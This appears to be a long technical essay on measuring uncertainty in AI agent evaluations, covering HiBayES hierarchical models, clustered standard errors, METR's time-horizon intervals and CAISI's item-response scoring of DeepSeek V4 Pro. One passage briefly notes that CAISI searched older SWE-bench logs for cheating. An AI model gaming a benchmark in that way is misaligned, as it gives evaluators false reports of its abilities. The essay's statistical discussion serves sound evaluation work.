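Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian framework that keeps track of runs and tasks separately. The researchers work at AISI, and they designed the framework to remain usable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It arranges results in nested levels: runs within a task, tasks within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain such as coding or reasoning. Like a GLMM, it adds up effects on the log-odds scale:

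log-odds of success = effect of the domain + effect of the task + effects of the language model and its settings

HiBayES treats the domain effects as draws from a normal distribution around an overall average, and does the same at the other levels. The overall average and the spread at each level also have priors. In the published examples, the prior for the overall average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on success rates between 12% and 88%.

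Software then draws thousands of combinations of values in proportion to how well they fit both the priors and the results. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate sequences of draws and check that they agree. The interval for each domain is the range that contains 95% of its draws.

Because the levels share information, a domain with few results borrows from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent averages 70% across several domains, and its true success rates differ between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points. In one domain it passes only 4 of 10 tasks. A ten-task score near 70% has a standard error of about 14.5 points, so the weight on the domain's own score is

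0.10²/(0.10² + 0.145²) ≈ 0.32

The pooled estimate is 0.32 × 40% + 0.68 × 70%, or about 60%. With 40 successes in 100 tasks, the weight on the 40% would rise to 0.83 and the estimate would be 45%. HiBayES does this pooling on the log-odds scale and estimates the spread between domains at the same time.

The evaluator also has to decide which effects and levels to include. HiBayES compares candidate statistical models by a score called WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new results and penalizes unnecessary complexity.

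### An agent example on GAIA

In the agent example, Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, all since superseded, on GAIA. They varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini did before answering. They planned ten runs per task, and the data contain 11,650 runs in total. GPT-4.5-preview has only 789 of these, fewer than five per task, but the method does not need equal numbers of runs.

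On most tasks, the agents always passed or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such data poorly, so the researchers also fitted a beta-binomial model. This model gives each combination of task, language model and reasoning effort its own success rate, and allows these rates to cluster near 0% and 100%. It had a better WAIC (widely applicable information criterion) than both a binomial model with the same effects and a simpler one without reasoning effort.

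The estimates suggest that more reasoning helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks. It helped o1 on the easy and medium tasks but not detectably on the hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues also cite the WAIC comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the best-fitting model differs from the simplest one in two ways, and either could explain the improvement.

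A later study of agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used HiBayES on two benchmarks of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode CTF. A model with tasks nested in benchmarks fitted best, and adding a domain level above the benchmarks made the fit slightly worse. With only two benchmarks, the data contain little information about how domains differ.

The published examples do not test the claim about very small samples, because the smallest benchmark in them, GAIA, has 165 tasks. On large benchmarks, HiBayES changes little. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions, and its interval for coding runs from 44% to 49% with HiBayES and from 44% to 50% with the textbook method. Luettgau and colleagues describe the ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about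 two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Bowyer and colleagues provide better evidence for small suites. They simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one text, and only a Bayesian model with a level for the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model, but its coverage stayed close to the target when the researchers drew the agents' success rates from a distribution that differed from the prior.

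AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Any such stopping rule needs an interval that works in small samples, because the textbook standard error is zero if the first two runs both succeed, which would make the estimate look perfectly precise.

### Tasks from the same source

A level for groups is one way to allow for tasks that resemble one another because they share a repository or scenario. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends is simpler. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from each result, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's total:

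clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals)/n

Suppose that 20 of the 50 tasks come from one software project and the other 30 each come from a different project. The agent that passed 35 tasks passes all 20 from the large project and 15 of the others. Its score is 0.7, so each success differs from the score by 0.3 and each failure by −0.7. The differences for the large project add up to 20 × 0.3 = 6, which is 36 when squared. The squared differences for the 30 single tasks add up to 8.7, which brings the total to 44.7. The standard error is therefore √44.7/50, or 13.4 points, compared with 6.5 points by the ordinary formula. The interval runs from about 44% to 96%, and the 50 tasks give about as much precision as 12 unrelated ones.

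The formula is unreliable when one group is this dominant. If the agent had passed 14 of the large project's 20 tasks and 21 of the other 30, that project's total would be zero and the clustered standard error would be only 5.0 points. That is smaller than the ordinary standard error, even though the evaluator would know no more about how projects differ.

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, avoids this by taking ρ, the share of variance that lies between groups, from earlier results. For 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks from each of two repositories (m = 20) and a ρ of 0.037, the design effect is 1.70, which gives an effective sample of 40/1.70, or about 23 tasks. Qiu measured the actual spread of scores and found that the 40 tasks were worth about 26 randomly chosen ones. The formula slightly underestimates the effective sample here because it assumes an unlimited supply of repositories, and only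 seven in the benchmark have at least 20 tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories was about as precise as a random sample of 40.

Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect brought its coverage to 94% or 95%, even when all 40 tasks came from a single repository. But Qiu's correction does not fix bias. Choosing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points because it overrepresented tasks from small repositories.

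### Uncertainty from runs to scenarios

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Microsoft researchers Milletarì and Kundu (2026) carry uncertainty from one level to the next without using priors. They define a scenario as a set of tools and a starting state, such as a retailer's systems. Each scenario has several tasks, and each task is run several times. Within a scenario, the variance of the score is the familiar B/n + W/(nK). They then apply the same reasoning to the average across scenarios, treating each scenario as one unit.

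The simulated example has 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The score is 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for generalized accuracy. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

Milletarì and Kundu also derive the uncertainty of pass^k. For one task with true success rate p and K runs, the variance of the usual estimate is

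sum over r from 1 to k of h(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

Here h(r) is the probability that two random selections of k runs out of the K share exactly r runs. With p at 90% and ten runs, the standard error of the plain success rate is 9.5 points. For pass^5, whose true value is 59%, it is 33 points. Averaging over many tasks reduces both standard errors, but reporting consistency requires considerably more data than reporting only the average.

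The researchers applied the framework to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, to compare the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training with reinforcement learning.

| Scenario | Tasks | Score before | Score after | Tasks that improved | Tasks that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 |
| Auto insurance | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 |
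| Consulting services | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 |
| Retail | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 |
| Banking support | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 |

The average score over the five scenarios before training is 51.8%. Its standard error depends on which new tasks the claim covers. For new tasks in the same five scenarios, combining the published standard errors gives 1.5 points. For other, similar business areas, the five scenario scores are a sample of five, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √5, which is 3.3 points. With so few scenarios, a 95% interval also uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, so it extends about 9 points to either side, and the 507 tasks do little to narrow it.

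Training raised the average by 9 points, but 126 of the 507 tasks got worse. A company that relies on one of those tasks could be worse off after the upgrade. But many of the declines are probably due to chance. Milletarì and Kundu count 164 tasks with a statistically significant change, up or down, when each task is tested on its own. About 25 of the 507 comparisons would pass that test even if nothing had changed. The researchers also used textbook intervals for single tasks, which are too narrow near 0% and 100%.

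### Priors, weak domains and plain averages

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the result depends on the prior, which can be true with only ten tasks. If an agent succeeds on all ten, an evaluator whose prior is equivalent to 118 earlier results, 99 of them successes, gets an interval from about 78% to 90%. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the interval is 72% to 99.8%.

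Bowyer and colleagues prefer a flat prior so that the interval reflects only the benchmark results. Luettgau and colleagues reply that evaluators rarely believe all success rates are equally likely, and that readers can criticize a prior that is stated. They recommend using mild priors and checking, before looking at the data, that these imply plausible scores. For a single agent's published score, the flat prior seems the better default, since readers may not share the evaluator's expectations. But a flat prior won't work at every level of a hierarchy, because a suite with two or three domains has too few to estimate the spread between them without an informative prior.

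The assumed spread between domains matters most for a weak domain. In the earlier example, the agent passed 4 of 10 tasks in one domain, and the pooled estimate was 60%. Assuming a spread of 5 points instead of 10 would raise the estimate to 67%, and assuming 20 points would lower it to 50%. In the HiBayES example on coding and reasoning, the prior for this spread has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2 percentage points for an agent near 70%. A spread that small would put the weak domain at 69%. The HiBayES example had thousands of answers, enough to override the prior and separate coding, at 47%, from reasoning, at 84%, but ten tasks per domain might not have been enough.

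Pooling is still right on average if the domains are similar, since a score of 4 out of 10 is then mostly bad luck. It is riskier when the evaluator is looking for an exception, such as a dangerous capability in one domain, because pooling pulls the estimate for an unusually strong domain down toward the rest. Publishing each domain's raw count of successes next to the pooled estimate lets readers see how far pooling has moved the estimate.

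The choice of statistical method can also change the conclusion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares five ways of estimating how much of the variation in agents' results comes from the language model. The estimates range from 3% to 27% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but only from 2% to 5% on GAIA.

Readers will find these statistical models harder to follow than an average. Luettgau and colleagues rate the checks HiBayES needs as difficult, and one of their rules for interpreting the output is easy to misuse. They call two language models equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. For example, one agent might pass 70 of 100 tasks, with an interval from about 60% to 78%, and another 6 of 10, with an interval from about 31% to 83%. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, although the second agent has been tested on only 10 tasks and could be far worse.

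A Wilson interval is enough when one agent runs once on each task in a single set of unrelated tasks, and anyone can check it with a calculator. A hierarchical model is worth the extra effort when a suite has repeated runs, related tasks and several domains, as long as the evaluator shows how much the estimate changes under other reasonable priors.

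## METR's time horizons and their wide intervals

One of the most widely cited results for AI agents is the 50% time horizon, estimated by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent's chance of success drops to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate in spring 2026 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

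The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours. METR's public dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 66 are very short steps in software work, 157 are longer tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 5 are research engineering problems. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The suite has 79 families of similar tasks.

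METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured times for only 5 of those.

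The agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR lists six runs per task for a new model on its dashboard, but describes eight as typical in a March analysis of the method's assumptions (METR, 2026).

A logistic curve connects the results to the human times. It makes the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises, which is the same as

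odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. METR finds the h and β that make each agent's results most probable. It weights each task by 1 over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

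Suppose an agent completes 80% of its 30-minute tasks and 20% of its 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The long tasks take humans 16 times as long, and the agent's odds are 16 times lower, so β is 1. The odds reach 1 at 2 hours, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, where the odds are 4, is 30 minutes.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

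The standard error of an average has a simple formula, but a point read off a fitted curve does not. METR uses the bootstrap, which treats the tasks in the suite as a stand-in for the population they came from and imitates drawing a new suite:

1. Draw families at random, as many as the suite has, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
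3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. A typical draw from the 79 families omits more than a third of them. Drawing whole families accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family, as clustered standard errors do.

Every repetition changes the tasks, so the interval corresponds to one for generalized accuracy. METR notes that the interval overstates how much the horizon would change if the same agent ran the same tasks again.

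More runs per task would barely narrow the interval. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in its results. With six runs per task, the standard error of its average success rate on tasks of this length is then 4% larger than with unlimited runs.

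### Why the upper end runs away

Most of the estimates below come from METR's January release. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 is the later figure that Lee reported.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.9 | 1.8 |
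| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Part of the lopsidedness comes from the logarithmic scale. An interval of 1 to 4 hours around an estimate of 2 hours extends by a factor of 2 in each direction, but looks uneven in hours. The last two columns remove this effect. For o3 they are nearly equal, while for Claude Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than twice as far from the estimate as the lower end.

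The rest comes from running out of hard tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 8 hours, and an agent completes 90% of the 30-minute tasks. The fitted horizon depends on its success rate at 8 hours as follows:

| Success on 8-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 15 hours |
| 70% | 46 hours |
| 80% | about 900 hours |

If an agent succeeds on fewer than 50% of the longest tasks, its horizon lies between two groups of tasks it has attempted, and a ten-point change in that success rate moves the horizon modestly. If it succeeds on more than 50%, the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the longest task. The better the agent does on the longest tasks, the flatter the curve becomes and the longer the task length at which it crosses 50%. For an agent with a 15-hour horizon and a 60% success rate on 31 unrelated long tasks, the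 standard error of that rate could be as large as 9 points, enough to move the horizon to about 8 or 40 hours.

In a standard approximation, the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon is roughly the standard error of the curve's log-odds at that horizon, divided by the steepness β. If the log-odds have a standard error of 0.4, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction when β is 1, and about 3.7 when β is 0.6. Because the approximation is symmetric on the log scale, it misses the very long upper end that resampling can reveal.

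The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR's David Rein wrote of this result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Adding longer tasks can narrow the intervals. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. On November 20, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports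 that the new suite includes much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The intervals in the table come from the older suite and don't apply to that estimate.

### Which models the intervals can separate

Because the intervals are wide, only large differences between models are clear. The interval for o3 ends at 3.4 hours and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 begins at 5 hours, so Claude Opus 4.6 clearly has the longer horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 is just as clearly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

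GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are much harder to tell apart. If their intervals were independent, one horizon would have to be about 2.8 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant, but the ratio of their estimates is 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate is a little over twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, which is also too small a difference to be significant. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

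The models faced the same tasks, however, so their intervals are not independent. METR resamples separately for each model, which loses the advantage of pairing. In each resample, an evaluator could instead draw one set of families and tasks, fit both models' curves to it and record the ratio of the two horizons. That ratio should vary less than the separate intervals suggest. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can do this.

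One of METR's checks shows how much pairing can matter. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in its old and new evaluation software and got horizons of 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4), respectively. The intervals mostly overlap, but a paired test on the task scores found that GPT-4o scored higher in the old software, with a statistically significant difference.

### Noise in the human times

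The bootstrap treats every human time as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

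To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which counts every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

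Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%, which is small compared with their existing width. A systematic error is more serious, because every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow by as much as one person typically differs from another.

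The growth rate is more robust than the horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The growth rate could still be off if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which can't be checked from the public data.

### The choice of tasks

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. The interval reflects only part of that uncertainty, because resampling draws only from the tasks already in METR's suite, which lacks some kinds of work.

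A few tasks can greatly affect a time horizon. Removing the 34 tasks that METR has made public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five research engineering problems, on which this model did far better than its predecessor. Models can be trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained this one on them, and METR found no sign of memorized answers. The lower figure is still well inside the interval from 5 to 66 hours.

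*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the original suite lay between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. METR's larger suite partly addresses this, but it also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a larger change in the trend than any of ErnestScribbler's. METR attributes these differences to the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

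Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and says that METR timed a small, biased group of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

METR concedes many of these criticisms. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and it compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The critics are right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can take over 12 hours of someone's job, but METR doesn't claim it does. Comparisons between models on this kind of software task are more reliable.

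### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

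An error in METR's calculation had a similar effect. Until March 2026, an unintended penalty on steep curves raised recent models' horizons, and removing it lowered them by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate this correction.

Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% for recent models. METR tested the alternatives by leaving out one family at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. After the correction for noisy human times, four curves put the horizon between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. These figures share the weaknesses of that correction, but they suggest that 12 hours is more likely too high than too low.

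Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared steepness and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This mostly affects the older models, whose horizons lie in or near the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

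In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold because an agent that fails half the time is of little use unsupervised. METR also publishes 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon is about 70 minutes at 80%, compared with 12 hours at 50%. METR finds similar growth at both levels. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

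## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, which helped produce NIST AI 800-3, also tests AI models. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That September 2025 announcement presented a comparison of seven models on 19 benchmarks. On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

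### Nine benchmarks in five domains

Three of the nine benchmarks test agents. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges, in which the agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a secret string. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes software bugs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The other six benchmarks consist of science questions, abstract puzzles and competition mathematics.

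| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (imputed) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | none | 46% |
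| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

Every model ran the agent tasks in the same simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The budget was 1 million "weighted tokens" for the hacking challenges and PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Tokens are weighted because a scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and rereading old text takes little compute. Each output token counts as 1 weighted token, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. An attempt that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 200,000 are new, therefore uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 =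 346,000 weighted tokens.

CAISI published 95% intervals for the combined scores but not for the individual benchmarks. It also did not state how many times each model ran each task.

### Standard errors in a later report

CAISI published the missing intervals two months later in an appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model. The appendix repeats V4 Pro's scores and gives a margin for all but the imputed one, such as 73.6 ± 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench. These margins are standard errors, so the 95% interval for PortBench runs from about 33% to 54%. This is more informative than CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which gave scores to a tenth of a percentage point, such as 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with no margins.

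The July report doesn't give the number of runs per task either, but its margins suggest one. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 ± 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, of which CAISI uses 489 tasks. The textbook formula for one run per task gives √(0.81 × 0.19/489), which is 1.8 points. The formula also reproduces all four margins that CAISI published for the 285 hacking challenges. One run per task would match CAISI's past practice, since the older SWE-bench logs that it searched for cheating in 2025 had one run per model on 498 tasks. V4 Pro's SWE-bench margin of 2.8 points is too large for one run on each of 489 tasks. It fits about 250 tasks, which suggests that V4 Pro's score comes from only half of the benchmark, though CAISI doesn't say so.

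CAISI must have used repeated runs for mathematics. V4 Pro scored 97.1% on OTIS-AIME, which has 30 problems, and the nearest scores a single pass can give are 96.7% and 100%. Seven runs of each problem would fit, with 204 successes in 210 attempts. The textbook formula, which treats all 210 results as independent, then gives the published margin of 1.2 points. The margins on the other two mathematics benchmarks fit the same pattern, with about four runs per problem. Miller warns against this pooled standard error because it is too small for generalized accuracy. If half the variance lies between problems, the correct standard error with seven runs is twice as large. GPT-5.5's perfect score on the 30 problems has a margin of ± 0.0, although a Wilson interval for 30 successes in 30 tasks would start at 89%.

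Pooling probably matters more on ExploitBench, an agent benchmark that CAISI added in July. In each of its 41 tasks, the agent tries to turn a flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack, and the grader checks 16 milestones. The margins of 0.9 to 1.1 points fit three runs of each task with every milestone counted as an independent result, which gives 1,968 results. But a task's milestones are steps toward the same attack, so an agent that gets stuck early misses many of them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 in the July report. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The difference could come from a small change in the set-up or from a true standard error well above 0.9.

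### One ability for each model

The combined score comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to analyze exams. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The log-odds of success are therefore θ − δ, which is the same equation as in the simplest GLMM with the sign of the task effect reversed. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Statisticians call this the one-parameter version of the model because each task has only one number, its difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a "discrimination" for each task, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

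CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings. In May it explained that each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. By that rule, the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12. In the July report, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, which is slightly more than tripling them every 200 points, so the same gap gives a factor of about 14.

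Fourteen times the odds doesn't mean fourteen times as many solved tasks. The gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 43% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

On whole benchmarks, the ratio is much smaller than 14. GPT-5.5's odds are 5.2 times V4 Pro's on the hacking challenges, 2.7 times on GPQA-Diamond and 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On a benchmark split evenly between the table's hard and easy tasks, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 80%, so the ratio would be only 4, even though it is 14 on every task.

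A mix of task difficulties can hardly explain a ratio as low as 1.5. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified have flawed tests that lower every model's score, and V4 Pro may be better at fixing bugs than at hacking. The one-parameter model can't represent that difference because it gives each AI model the same ability on every task.

The combined score therefore depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark in the table, so these two benchmarks account for two fifths of the weight. V4 Pro's deficits to GPT-5.5 on them are its largest or nearly its largest. If only the nine listed benchmarks counted, one OTIS-AIME problem would have about as much influence as 11 bug-fixing tasks. Equal weights are reasonable, but different weights could move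 V4 Pro's score by more than 28 points.

### 800 against 749

V4 Pro scores 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(28² + 46²), or 54 points, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to 105 and just includes zero. V4 Pro's odds of success could be anywhere from slightly lower than GPT-5.4 mini's to about 1.8 times as high. By the same calculation, V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 160 to 238 points, which is a clear difference.

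The errors are probably not independent, since both models were tested on mostly the same tasks. A paired analysis might well show V4 Pro significantly ahead. CAISI didn't publish one and called the two scores similar, which is a fair reading of the intervals. It also compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, its American reference model, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

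GPT-5.4 mini has the wider interval, perhaps because technical problems left it without an ARC-AGI-2 score, so its result is based on four domains. The July score for Kimi K3 is a more extreme case. UK AISI and CAISI explain that its interval is wider than other models' because the whole estimate comes from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. The other models' hacking scores are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the kind of hacking ExploitBench tests.

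CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated the ± 28, so readers can't tell whether the interval applies only to these tasks or also to similar ones. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should always make this clear.

### How to impute a score

V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking challenges is partly a prediction. The model attempted only a subset of the 285 tasks, and CAISI used item response theory (IRT) to predict its results on the rest. CAISI has not published the size of the subset or why the model did not attempt the other tasks.

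The evaluator generally estimates each task's difficulty from the other models' results, and V4 Pro's ability from the tasks it did attempt, possibly along with its results on other benchmarks. The formula then gives a chance of success for each missing task, and the evaluator adds these chances to the observed successes. Suppose V4 Pro solved 50 of the 100 tasks it attempted, but those 100 were among the easier ones. If the formula gives an average chance of 22% on the other 185, the expected total is 50 + 41 = 91 successes, or 32% of 285. Reporting the raw 50% would be much more misleading about V4 Pro's performance on the full benchmark.

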